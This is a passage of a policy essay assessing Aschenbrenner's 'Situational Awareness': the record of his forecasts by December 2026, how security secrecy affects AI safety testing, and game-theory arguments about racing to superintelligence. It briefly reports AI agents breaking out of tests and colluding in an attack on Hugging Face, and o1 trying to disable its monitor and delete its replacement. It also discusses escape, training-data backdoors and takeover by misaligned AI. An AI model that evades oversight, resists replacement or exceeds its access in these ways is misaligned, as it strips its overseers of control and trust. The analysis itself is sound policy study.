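Bensinger mainly objects that Aschenbrenner's plan requires several scientific breakthroughs within a few years, in a field that has moved more slowly than forecasters expected, while AI's abilities have grown faster than expected. The plan also depends on superintelligence being expensive. If it took much less computing power than Aschenbrenner thinks, the government could not keep it to itself or stay far enough ahead to be careful.

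This disagreement about alignment explains much of the disagreement about treaties. Suppose, for illustration, that racing carefully has a 95% chance of ending well, that a successful treaty would guarantee a good outcome, and that a failed attempt at one would waste time and reduce the chance to 90%. The attempt is then worth making only if it has a better than even chance of success. If racing instead has a 10% chance of ending well, and a failed attempt reduces it to 5%, a treaty is worth trying if it has slightly more than a 5% chance of success. Aschenbrenner and Bensinger could therefore agree about how hard it is to negotiate with China and still recommend opposite policies.

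Aschenbrenner's best answer is that a treaty is unlikely, however frightening the alternative. He thinks somebody will still build superintelligence if negotiations fail, and he would rather it were a government with a lead and some time to spend on safety. That is a reason to prepare to use a lead if diplomacy fails, but he goes further and wants the race to start early. The evidence on alignment has also moved somewhat against him. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, thinks research on deceptive behaviour in AI models weakens the case for Aschenbrenner's optimism about alignment, and OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents worked together in the July attack on Hugging Face. This evidence doesn't show that alignment is impossible, and current models are far from superintelligent.

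### The forecast's record by December 2026

Most of the essay's political predictions are not yet due.

| Prediction | Aschenbrenner's date | Position in December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington takes fright and debates an AGI Manhattan Project | Around 2026 or 2027 | Security officials have taken a larger role, but the president rejects a slowdown and no such project is under serious public debate | Partly right, with a year left |
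| A government AGI project is under way | Between late 2026 and 2028 | None that the public knows of | Not yet due |
| The leading laboratories merge | At the same time as the project | They remain competitors | Not yet due |
| China launches a formidable AGI effort | Likely by the time Washington takes fright | Little public evidence of one | Doubtful so far, with no firm deadline |
| An intelligence explosion begins | 2028 or 2029 | | Not yet due |
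| Superintelligence exists | 2030 | | Not yet due |

Two earlier evaluations reached similar results. Harris (2026), in *How did Leopold do?*, judged in March that the government's response was behind the forecast and infrastructure investment was ahead of it. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded eight predictions mid-year, with three on track, one wrong, two open (including The Project) and two too early to judge. The scorecard relies partly on Harris, and both authors used Anthropic's Claude for much of the research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent reviews.

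The forecast has been most accurate about alarm in Washington. Aschenbrenner expected a frightening demonstration, such as "autonomously hacking critical systems." The July break-in at Hugging Face was similar, though Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure. In the following months, Trump signed an accord with the AI companies, put the director of national intelligence in charge of a task force and opened a channel to Beijing for reporting incidents. Security officials did get involved, as Aschenbrenner predicted, but they have been coordinating agencies and overseeing companies' promises, while he expected them to be asking how quickly they could build AGI.

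"Situational Awareness" predicts a government AI project in loose terms. It does not insist on nationalisation, and it predicts that the government will act late, so slow government action is also consistent with the forecast. A stricter test would require that the leading laboratories work as one organisation, that their core researchers have moved to a secure site, and that the government directs the work. As far as outsiders can tell, none of these has happened. The Genesis Mission invokes the Manhattan Project but has a different purpose, and ordinary defence contracts with several competing companies should not count.

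The merger looks no closer. Aschenbrenner thought the companies might join more or less voluntarily, as they had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023. The September 2026 accord closely resembles those commitments, but its signatories agreed to accept auditors and did not agree to pool their chips. In one respect the industry has moved further from a merger, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now release rival models within days of each other.

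The missing Chinese effort is the most serious problem for the forecast, because much of Aschenbrenner's case for speed depends on it. In the discussion of Harris's evaluation, one reader saw no sign of an arms race. Another thought Chinese companies had become much more competitive since 2024, but found little evidence of a state-backed push to scale up towards AGI. Harris posted a reply from Claude that cited $2.5 billion in chip smuggling and Linwei Ding's conviction in January 2026 for stealing Google's chip secrets. Those are signs of fierce competition and espionage, but not necessarily of a race to superintelligence. China could also have a secret programme, and Aschenbrenner's deadline for the Chinese effort depends on when one thinks Washington became alarmed.

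Aschenbrenner was clearly wrong about freely downloadable models. He expected them to lag the best private models by a couple of years, but the scorecard put the gap at three to six months in mid-2026. If China can download a nearly equivalent model months later, securing an American laboratory protects its lead only for those months, and a project that exists mainly for security achieves less than he thought. A reader objected that these models are still too far behind to make the race less urgent, and that investors plainly expect the private ones to keep an advantage. Both points could be true, since a six-month lead can be very profitable for a company and still be too short for the safety delay Aschenbrenner has in mind.

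Dubach finds the essay's forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. He also notes that commercial deals and looser export controls went against the security response Aschenbrenner expected, though Washington tightened those controls again in November. This weakens the claim of inevitability, because Aschenbrenner expected rising investment and stronger models to lead governments almost automatically to The Project. Investment and models have so far advanced on schedule, but the government has responded with task forces, voluntary agreements and export rules. Aschenbrenner can fairly answer that AGI has not arrived either, and that he expected the decisive change only when it was very close.

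## What security rules and secrecy do to safety research

Some of the secrecy Aschenbrenner expected has arrived, even though the AI laboratories have not merged as he predicted. In June 2026 Trump told security agencies to develop classified tests for frontier models, and officials reportedly ordered the government's main AI testing centre to stop publishing its findings. A lead might give safety researchers more time, but they also need access to models and a way to check each other's results, and security rules can take away both.

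### What a secure project would demand

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects the core researchers to work in a SCIF, a room built to prevent eavesdropping, but he says little about how the rules would work. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) gives much more detail. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 people, including intelligence professionals, special forces operators and researchers at leading laboratories. They want much tighter security at the laboratories even if the government never starts a project.

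Vetting would cover researchers' past travel and where their relatives live. Security staff would then monitor communications continuously and could ask for personal phones and laptops. The project would move to new buildings far from cities, where spies would find it harder to hide. It would also try to keep sensitive details out of municipal records and responses to freedom-of-information requests, so the public would know less about it than about an ordinary data centre.

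They go this far because ideas are easier to steal than files. Researchers told them that a single insight could make training ten times as efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes.

Vetting would affect researchers from abroad most. One senior researcher estimated that well over half of researchers at the frontier laboratories were born outside the United States, many of them in China. Harris and Harris say that the Chinese government pressures such people, including some US citizens, through their families. They want a faster clearance process that would still admit foreign talent, but accept that the project would have to give up some expertise for security. If 60% of a team came from abroad and half of those failed the checks, the team would lose 30% of its members. Safety researchers might be especially hard to replace, because fewer people have experience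 in their field.

The plan also tries to protect dissent through legal protection for whistleblowers, a duty to report problems, and an ombudsman for AI control with some authority over what the project develops and deploys. Overseers would talk to researchers directly instead of relying on their managers. Some researchers told Harris and Harris that their employers discouraged contact with the government, so by their account these measures would improve on how the companies operate.

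But the two authors also want an executive order that would let laboratories fire people over background checks without risking wrongful termination lawsuits. A manager could use a failed check to remove a critic, who might never see the evidence. Aschenbrenner's limits on leaving would also make it harder for researchers to resign and warn the public. He published "Situational Awareness" only after OpenAI had fired him, and he would probably have needed permission to publish it under the rules he proposes.

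Harris and Harris blacked out parts of their public report, including a passage on what would help most if the United States were in a close race with China and did not trust its methods for controlling AI. Outside researchers therefore can't assess the plan's answer to one of its most important safety questions.

The table separates restrictions that governments have already introduced from those that are still proposals.

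| Rule | Who loses access | Safety work that suffers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict vetting | Foreign-born researchers | Finding and fixing faults, with fewer experts | Proposed |
| Secure sites and compartments | Academics and staff on other teams | Replication, and spotting dangers that cross teams | Proposed for a national project |
| Monitoring and limits on leaving | The project's own staff | Whistleblowing | Proposed |
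| Classified tests and unpublished results | Outside evaluators and the public | Checking whether the tests are any good | In force for some US government tests |
| American review before foreign testing | Foreign governments' testers | A second, independent test before release | Requested by the White House, with one model known to be withheld |
| No cooperation with China | Chinese researchers | Shared warnings and methods | Proposed, but the two governments have opened a channel for reporting incidents |

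### How the American institute lost its public voice

The United States set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the centre would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also compare American systems with those of adversaries and resist burdensome foreign regulation.

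The U.S. Department of Commerce mentioned "covert, malicious behavior" only as something to look for in adversaries' AI, but safety researchers also worry about it in American systems. In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw the institute's new name as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness.

The centre's core work stayed largely the same after its name changed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 assessments, and all five major American developers had agreed to give it models before release. Companies also gave it versions with weaker safeguards, and the new agreements allowed tests in classified environments, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.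 Government involvement had therefore increased one kind of safety testing, since few outside researchers can study a frontier model with its safeguards reduced.

The order that Trump signed on 2 June created a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spying agency, decides which models cross the threshold for official attention. Agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

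A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises that report, says CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally. Some officials thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible. He argued that open findings help later researchers, and pointed out that CAISI had warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. He objected to this much secrecy even though he supported American leadership in AI and praised the NSA's expertise.

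The ban was not complete. In July CAISI and its British counterpart published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. But Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained that CAISI no longer published its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The centre had also lost two directors in four months, including the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, who lasted four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, so secrecy does not explain all of the centre's troubles.

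Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026) reported that the White House finalised its testing framework in August, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems. More than a month later, officials had still not released the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Researchers therefore couldn't check whether the tests measured what officials thought they did.

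The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. Suppose a testing team misses a dangerous ability in one model out of five. If a second team misses it just as often, but independently, both will miss it in only one model out of 25. If the second team uses the first team's test, it will probably repeat many of the same mistakes, and the second check will be worth much less.

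### Britain's turn to security and its loss of a model

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It told the institute to concentrate on serious dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, not on bias or free speech, and set up a team on criminal misuse. The institute continued its research on loss of control, and later that year it launched a fund for work on alignment. So a government can describe its work as security and still study the questions that safety researchers care about.

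The bigger change for British testers came in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which relays a Politico report, quotes an American official who said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The official said the government wanted to protect American systems before sharing the models with partners.

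The only documented loss so far is Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic did not give the institute and said was available only to some American organisations. The institute's director told a parliamentary committee that his staff still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Britain may lose only a few weeks if American reviews are short, but a second test is most useful before release, when the company can still fix what the testers find.

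Earlier in 2026, the US government imposed a broader restriction, blocking Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Taken literally, that would deny access to a British safety researcher at an American university as well as to a Chinese spy.

The stated reason for these limits is that the models could help hackers. Washington might have imposed some of the limits even if it did not want a lead over China, but they still show what happens to outside testing when security officials control access.

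### What secrecy did in the Manhattan Project

The atomic bomb project limited what its workers were told, and its military head, General Leslie Groves, wanted each person to know only what the job required. This created a danger at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In his talk "Los Alamos from Below", the physicist Richard Feynman recalled that his colleague Emilio Segrè visited the plant and found workers handling uranium solution in a way that could have started a chain reaction. The officers in charge knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, but they didn't know that a far smaller amount is dangerous in water, which slows the neutrons and makes them more likely to split atoms.

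Scientists at Los Alamos worked out what quantities of nuclear material were safe, and Feynman went to Oak Ridge to explain them. He first had to persuade the officers to let the plant's staff know what they were handling. Once they agreed, the staff could redesign their procedures. The staff had lacked the knowledge to handle the dangerous material safely, and the scientists who had that knowledge couldn't see the material. Such a failure is plausible, although Feynman told the story some thirty years later and liked a good anecdote.

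Secrecy also weakened dissent, though it didn't silence it. In June 1945 a committee in Chicago under the physicist James Franck warned of a nuclear arms race and proposed demonstrating the bomb before using it on a city. The next month, 70 scientists there signed a petition by Leo Szilárd asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan knew the surrender terms and refused them. The petition went through official channels and did not reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima. He might well have ignored it, but secrecy also kept the public from considering the argument.

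Joseph Rotblat later wrote that when he left the Manhattan Project, he had to hide his reasons from his colleagues. His departure therefore couldn't prompt them to reconsider.

The Oak Ridge case supports having an ombudsman who can look into every part of an AI project. The solution would be harder to copy, because Los Alamos had people who understood neutrons well enough to calculate a safe amount of uranium, whereas nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe. An AI project would therefore need outside ideas more than Los Alamos did.

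### Why safety may need strong security

Aschenbrenner's best argument for these rules is that careful developers gain nothing from their precautions if someone steals the model. He writes that the world would then depend on the precautions of China or North Korea. Harris and Harris point out that a leader with more chips could still get more out of the stolen model than the thief. But the leader would have much less reason to think it could delay for six months without losing its lead.

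Security can also prevent accidents directly. A spy who tampered with the training data could plant a hidden flaw that made the system unsafe, however well its developers had aligned it. An AI would find it harder to escape from a site without an internet connection. Stricter isolation might have stopped OpenAI's agents from reaching Hugging Face in July.

A state could also do safety work that companies avoid. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) proposes that the government compel the leading laboratories to share safety research and train their riskiest models in secure government data centres. Researchers there could learn how models deceive people by deliberately training some to misbehave, which may be too dangerous for a private company to do. The proposal would also give outside academics facilities for studying the inner workings of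 large models, which few can afford to do now.

This is a serious reply to critics who treat every government project as a threat to research, but it depends on the government using its power to require tests. Trump's June order rules out mandatory licensing or approval before release, and companies can still decline to take part. So far the government has adopted some of the secrecy of a state project without the compulsory testing that would help to justify it.

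The foundation's plan would also have the government build models far more powerful than companies could afford. The foundation accepts that this might produce a superintelligence too early, because it hopes to catch the dangers under controlled conditions. A leak or a mistake at a government site could therefore do more harm than one at a company.

### What can stay public

Weights are the easiest thing to keep secret without harming research. Others can learn how often a model lies or helps with an attack without the developer publishing its weights, and testers can study the weights inside a secure building. The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to check the classified standards. These centres already have secure facilities and staff, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. But several work for the Defense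 Department, which includes the NSA, so they may hesitate to embarrass the department.

A summary of test results usually gives a rival little help. Harris and Harris use published tests of OpenAI's o1 model to argue that loss of control is a real danger. In 2% of cases in one test, o1 tried to switch off a system that was monitoring it. In 13% of cases in another, it tried to delete the model due to replace it. A competitor could not build o1 from these figures, but because they are public, readers can weigh the argument.

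Publishing the details of an attack needs more care, because a report that explains exactly how to make a model write malicious code could help criminals straight away. Computer security researchers often tell the manufacturer first and publish after it has had time to fix the flaw. AI testers could do the same.

Algorithms are the hardest to separate from safety findings. Training with human feedback began partly as a way to make AI follow people's intentions, and it also made chatbots much more useful. If a project discovered a similar method today, publishing it would help other developers make their systems safer but might also help China catch up. Classifying every such method would protect the project's lead but leave rivals to build less safe systems, which is a bad trade-off if it would be a disaster for everyone when a rival lost control of its AI.

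Some research could continue on freely downloadable models. The best of these are only months behind the newest systems, so academics could replicate many findings without entering a secure site. They would still miss dangers that appear first in the newest systems.

Harris and Harris rule out relying on trust in any agreement with China, but they want the project to develop chips that could verify one. They also want American spies to find out whether Chinese developers can control their AI. Published Chinese safety research would answer part of that question more easily. If both countries classify their failures, each will have to spy on the other to learn from them.

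The most practical approach is therefore to guard weights and the most valuable training methods closely, delay publishing the details of attacks, and publish failure rates and test methods unless officials can give a specific reason not to. The June order lets officials decide what is appropriate, and an agency whose daily work is guarding secrets will probably publish too little.

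## Arguments that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that winning a race to superintelligence would leave the winner worse off than not racing. If they are right, a national project would be a mistake however well guarded it was. They start from what advocates of racing already believe and try to show that those beliefs are reasons not to race.

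The argument rests on two assumptions. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, as Aschenbrenner expects. The other is that governments know this, act rationally and care above all about survival. The case for racing also depends on both assumptions, because a country that came second could recover if the advantage weren't decisive, and there would be no rivals to race against if other governments hadn't noticed it.

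Katzke and Futerman conclude that a country in such a race would face three dangers. A rival might attack its project, the builders might lose control of the system, and whoever controlled the system might end the country's own democracy. The country has to survive all of them to win. If it had an 80% chance of surviving each, it would survive all three only 51% of the time. (These percentages are only an illustration.)

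### Why a rival might attack

Futerman had already argued, in his reply to Aschenbrenner, that a nuclear power would have a strong reason to attack a rival close to superintelligence. He and Katzke add that Chinese leaders might use a cyberattack or a few conventional missiles against American data centres and chip factories, hoping not to provoke a nuclear response. They would have to act before the American system was finished, because afterwards an attack would fail.

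Katzke and Futerman doubt that the United States could hide its project, since China could monitor electricity use, supply chains and the movements of researchers. China might see no need to attack if it expected to win, but the race would then be so close that the United States would have no lead to use for safety work.

Better security doesn't solve the problem. If Chinese spies can steal the project's results, the United States gains only a small lead. If they can't, China loses its peaceful way of keeping up and has more reason to use force.

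This shows that a rival would have a motive to attack, but not that it would do so. Soviet spies learned about the Manhattan Project, and Moscow responded by building its own bomb, though it was also an American ally at the time and had no practical way to strike Los Alamos. Before attacking, Chinese leaders would have to be fairly sure which data centres mattered and how close the project was to success. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of commissioned papers, asks whether this ambiguous period before AGI is more dangerous than the race itself.

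The argument assumes that governments understand the stakes of superintelligence, but China's government may not yet. An American crash programme could change that, and so give China a motive to attack.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also warns against an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, because rivals would try to stop it, at first through covert sabotage or cyberattacks and as a last resort by bombing data centres. The paper argues that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace by deterring every state from trying to build superintelligence. It calls this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and says it is describing a situation that may soon exist, not recommending attacks.

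Deterrence of this kind would not require the two governments to trust each other, which is its main attraction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that it could last. Sabotage can destroy a large data centre, but it can't stop chips and algorithms from improving elsewhere, so a dangerous project would eventually fit into a smaller, less visible data centre. Stronger defences could also make cyberattacks and covert sabotage fail, which would leave missiles as the only threat. Aschenbrenner's secure site would push rivals towards missiles. A government might also bomb a building because it mistakenly believed that a rival was training a superintelligence there.

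They would still consider deterrence if a catastrophe or a rival's victory seemed imminent, because even a temporary halt would give researchers more time. They can't say whether deterrence would carry a higher risk of nuclear war than a race. They think a race would also raise that risk, by giving governments less time to settle crises and by speeding up the development of military AI that could locate submarines or attack command systems.

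### Why a sudden advantage leaves little time for control

Katzke and Futerman argue that the risk of losing control of a superintelligence must be greater if the system would give a decisive military advantage, though they don't estimate how likely loss of control is. The damage would be worse, since a system able to defeat every foreign army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. Loss of control would also be more likely, because a decisive advantage requires very fast progress.

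This is because military advantage is relative. The winner has to defeat whatever forces its rivals have at the time, including their best AI, and any alliance they might form. If the closest rival is a few months behind, the leader's AI has to improve enormously in those months.

Suppose a decisive gap equals ten years of AI progress at today's rate. For that gap to open within China's average lag of seven months, AI would have to improve about 17 times as fast as it does today. If safety researchers took six months to develop and test a control method, AI would meanwhile make more than eight years of progress at today's rate. A method designed for the older systems might well fail on the new ones.

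With a two-year lead, AI would need to improve only five times as fast, and the same six months would bring two and a half years of ordinary progress. So even if Katzke and Futerman are right about speed, a longer lead could make control easier, which is roughly what Aschenbrenner claims.

Katzke and Futerman argue in a footnote that if AI progressed more slowly, a country that pulled ahead would be less likely to gain a decisive advantage, because its rivals would see the advantage coming and could steal its work or attack in time. Many of the gains would also spread abroad. An advocate of a lead therefore has to hope that AI will improve too fast for China to respond but slowly enough for safety researchers to keep up. Nobody has shown that such a speed exists, though it may.

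Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the advantage would be decisive. If AI improves in many small steps, a country at step 30 might dominate a country at step 15 but not one at step 29. Distillation and theft make it easier to catch up than to pull ahead. Military strength also depends on how many weapons a country can manufacture, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow. They conclude that a decisive advantage is less likely than advocates of racing claim, though they accept that an intelligence explosion could open a large gap quickly.

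Together, the two papers challenge a government's case for racing, because the race is very dangerous if progress is sudden and coming second is not a disaster if progress is gradual.

Gradual progress would also be a problem for Katzke and Futerman's argument. They want states to agree not to start a superintelligence project, and such an agreement is easiest to write if the project is clearly different from ordinary AI development. If companies approach superintelligence through a series of useful products, each only a little better than the last, governments may never face a clear decision about whether to start building it. A lead could still be worth having in that case, because AI can make a country much stronger militarily without making it able to defeat everyone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out, though, that slow development would give states and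 societies time to adapt.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing would also make safety tests less useful. A test that finds a model unsafe helps only if the developer can then stop, and a developer determined to win may not be able to. They add that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

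### What victory could do to the winner

A successful American project would put a system stronger than any army under the control of a company, a project leader or part of the national security establishment. Katzke and Futerman argue that those people could use it at home as well as abroad. Congress and the courts could not force them to obey. A race would make this worse, because the project would have to move quickly and in secret, without public debate about who should control the system or which orders it should refuse.

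Aschenbrenner relies partly on generals who would refuse illegal orders, but a superintelligence could replace many of the people whose refusal matters. Katzke and Futerman think the system itself would have to follow constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions. Building such a system requires work in law and political philosophy as well as computer science, and developers in a race may not wait for that work to be done.

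Solving alignment would leave much of the danger in place. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways AGI could cause a catastrophe: a takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of AI by whoever controls it, a preventive war, a series of disruptions that society can't absorb, and a gradual transfer of power to AI that does what its owners want. If each had an independent 5% chance of happening, the combined risk would be about 23%. Solving alignment would remove only the first, reducing the total to about 19%.

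An advocate of racing can reply that a Chinese victory would threaten American democracy even more. The reply is strong if China is sure to build superintelligence unless the United States builds it first. But if China would hold back when the United States did, racing creates a danger that both countries could have avoided.

### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman think the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to race. Opponents of a treaty often describe it instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. The table shows what one state gets from each outcome in Katzke and Futerman's example.

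| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

If the rival holds back, the state prefers to hold back too, because 10 is more than 2. If the rival races, the state prefers to race, because 1 is more than 0.

The payoff table in the December 2024 version of the paper is confusing. Game theorists normally list the row player's payoff first. Under that convention, restraint is the best choice whatever the rival does, so there would be no dilemma. The numbers match the paper's text only if the second number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

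A state can't be sure what its rival will do. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Restraint is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is therefore worth more if p is above 1/9, or about 11%. If the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0 instead of 10, 2, 1 and 0, the state ranks the outcomes in the same order, but p must be above 1/2 for restraint to be worth more.

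Katzke and Futerman say their analysis holds even if states only mildly prefer mutual restraint. The game is a trust dilemma whether that preference is mild or strong. But a state with a mild preference needs much more confidence in its rival to choose restraint, and the United States and China lack that confidence in each other.

### When a state would rather win alone

The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if a state prefers winning alone to mutual restraint. Suppose it values a safe victory at 12, mutual restraint at 10 and any disaster at 0. If it thinks the risk of disaster from racing alone is below about 17%, racing alone is worth more than 10, and the state will race even if it is certain that its rival won't. The risk would have to be about 83% for racing alone to be worth only 2, as in the table above.

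Katzke and Futerman's numbers therefore imply a very high risk of disaster, although that risk includes war and the loss of democracy as well as loss of control. Their argument is easier to make because they assume that states care only about survival. Such a state gains nothing extra from victory, so even a small risk makes mutual restraint better. But Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand, and a government that shared his hope would accept some risk to get it.

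Even a state that cares only about survival might build superintelligence. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to succeed and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds the system. If it waits, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build the system instead, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance, outcomes the United States considers equally bad. It builds the system because that is the smaller risk.

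In this example, the United States would have to be more than 90% sure of Chinese restraint before it waited, far above the 11% in the paper's table. A threshold of 11% would make sense here only if building the system carried an 89% risk. The paper's answer is that loss of control is not the only danger. If there were also a 20% chance of war and a 20% chance of a coup, the total risk of building would rise to about 42%, and the United States would need to be only 58% sure.

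In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) tests the same disagreement with a simpler game. Two players each decide whether to let AI systems design their own successors. A player who does so gains a benefit of 1 and causes both players expected damage of r. The result depends on how large r is and on whether a second project adds to the danger.

| Damage r | Two projects are twice as dangerous as one | Two projects are no more dangerous than one |
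|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Both build and both gain | Both build and both gain |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Prisoner's dilemma | Both build and both gain |
| Above 1 | Neither builds, whatever the other does | Trust dilemma |

In the right-hand column, the danger comes from the technology itself, so if one project would end in disaster, the other would too. Conitzer compares this to two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles anyway, the other gains nothing by going without. He thinks the truth is probably somewhere between the two columns. He also finds it odd that anyone would race in the trust dilemma, since doing nothing is the obvious default. His best explanation is that companies got into the habit of pushing ahead when AI was less dangerous.

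*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND study, finds that both countries in a race are likely to speed up when the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks. This does not necessarily contradict Katzke and Futerman, because in the study's basic model exactly one country is certain to develop AGI. The countries choose only how fast to go, so they can't agree that nobody will build it. When the perceived risks exceed the benefits of being first, cooperation becomes more stable, much as Katzke and Futerman would expect. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that adding risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

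The model by Roussel and colleagues allows a rough estimate of when states would race, face a trust dilemma or pause. The estimate assumes that two equally capable states are in a winner-takes-all race, are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible, and value losing safely at 0 and winning safely at 1. By the paper's formulas, they race if they consider loss of control less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a trust dilemma. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. If the winner's advantage is only 70% as large, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

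In this model, a government would race if it considered loss of control no worse than a rival's victory, as in the 10% and 20% example. This is partly because the model's pause only makes the race safe, and one side still wins. A lasting agreement not to build superintelligence would be easier to accept, because neither side would lose.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also begin with a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and restraint alone 0. They lower mutual racing to 1 because of the dangers, and racing alone to 3 because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these payoffs, racing still does as well as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend the numbers only as a ranking and ask readers not to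 rely on them.

A better argument for restraint is that each side's choice affects the other's. Suppose China had a 50% chance of holding back if the United States did, but only a 10% chance if the United States raced. With the same payoffs, restraint would be worth 1.5 to the United States and racing 1.2. If China had a 50% chance of holding back in either case, racing would be worth more, at 2. So the case for restraint depends heavily on how much the American choice affects China's. The evidence that China is not yet racing to AGI supports the view that China still has a choice.

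### Tegmark's suicide race

Max Tegmark's essay against the entente strategy, *The Hopium Wars*, argues that the race to AGI is a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either builds AGI. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark thinks both sides would lose this race because people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it.

This argument depends only on a high probability of losing control, not on a decisive military advantage or a theory of how states behave. Tegmark challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He doesn't believe companies that claim to have a secret plan, because a company that might lose the race would want its competitors to have the plan too. By the same reasoning, the US government would have a motive to share its safety methods with China, though some of those methods would also make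 Chinese models more capable.

Tegmark proposes developing "tool AI" instead of racing, and defines it as controllable AI that helps people achieve specific goals. Each country would set safety standards for AI as it does for drugs and aircraft. A company seeking to release AGI would have to show that the risk was below a set level, just as the builder of a nuclear reactor must for the risk of a meltdown. For AGI that might be uncontrollable, the standards would cover development as well as release. He expects countries to adopt such standards out of self-interest, without a treaty. He thinks the United States and China would then have reason to harmonise their rules and press other countries to adopt them.

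One reader of the essay thought the real disagreement was about which disaster is more likely. The reader noted that Amodei puts the chance of doom at 5% to 25%, and guessed that he puts the chance of permanent authoritarian rule at 50% to 75% if nobody acts to prevent it. If racing carries a 15% risk of doom, holding back would remove that risk entirely, and the two outcomes are equally bad, then racing is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of permanent authoritarian rule by more than 15 percentage points. Someone who put the chance of losing control at 80% could not justify racing under the same assumptions, because racing could cut a 75% risk by at most 75 points.

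Tool AI has also become harder to distinguish from AGI since Tegmark wrote in 2024. OpenAI's agents broke out of their tests in July 2026, so some systems well short of superintelligence may already fail his requirement that people can control them. If he is right about the danger, this makes a strict standard more necessary, but the standard would also be more disruptive than he suggested because it would restrict products that companies already depend on.

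### How reliable verification has to be

If the race is a trust dilemma, each side needs evidence that the other is holding back. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes an advocate of racing who considers it nearly impossible to enforce any treaty. Katzke and Futerman reply that this view assumes stricter enforcement than a trust dilemma requires. Inspectors would have to catch nearly all cheating in a prisoner's dilemma, where a state cheats whenever it can. In a trust dilemma, a state cheats only if it thinks its rival is cheating, so inspectors only have to keep each side confident enough that the other is complying.

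Their own example shows how good the inspections would have to be. The United States starts out 80% sure that China will hold back. If inspectors look for a secret project and find nothing, how much this reassures the United States depends on how likely they were to find one if it existed.

| Risk from building superintelligence | Confidence in China needed for restraint | Share of secret projects that inspectors must be able to catch |
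|---|---|---|
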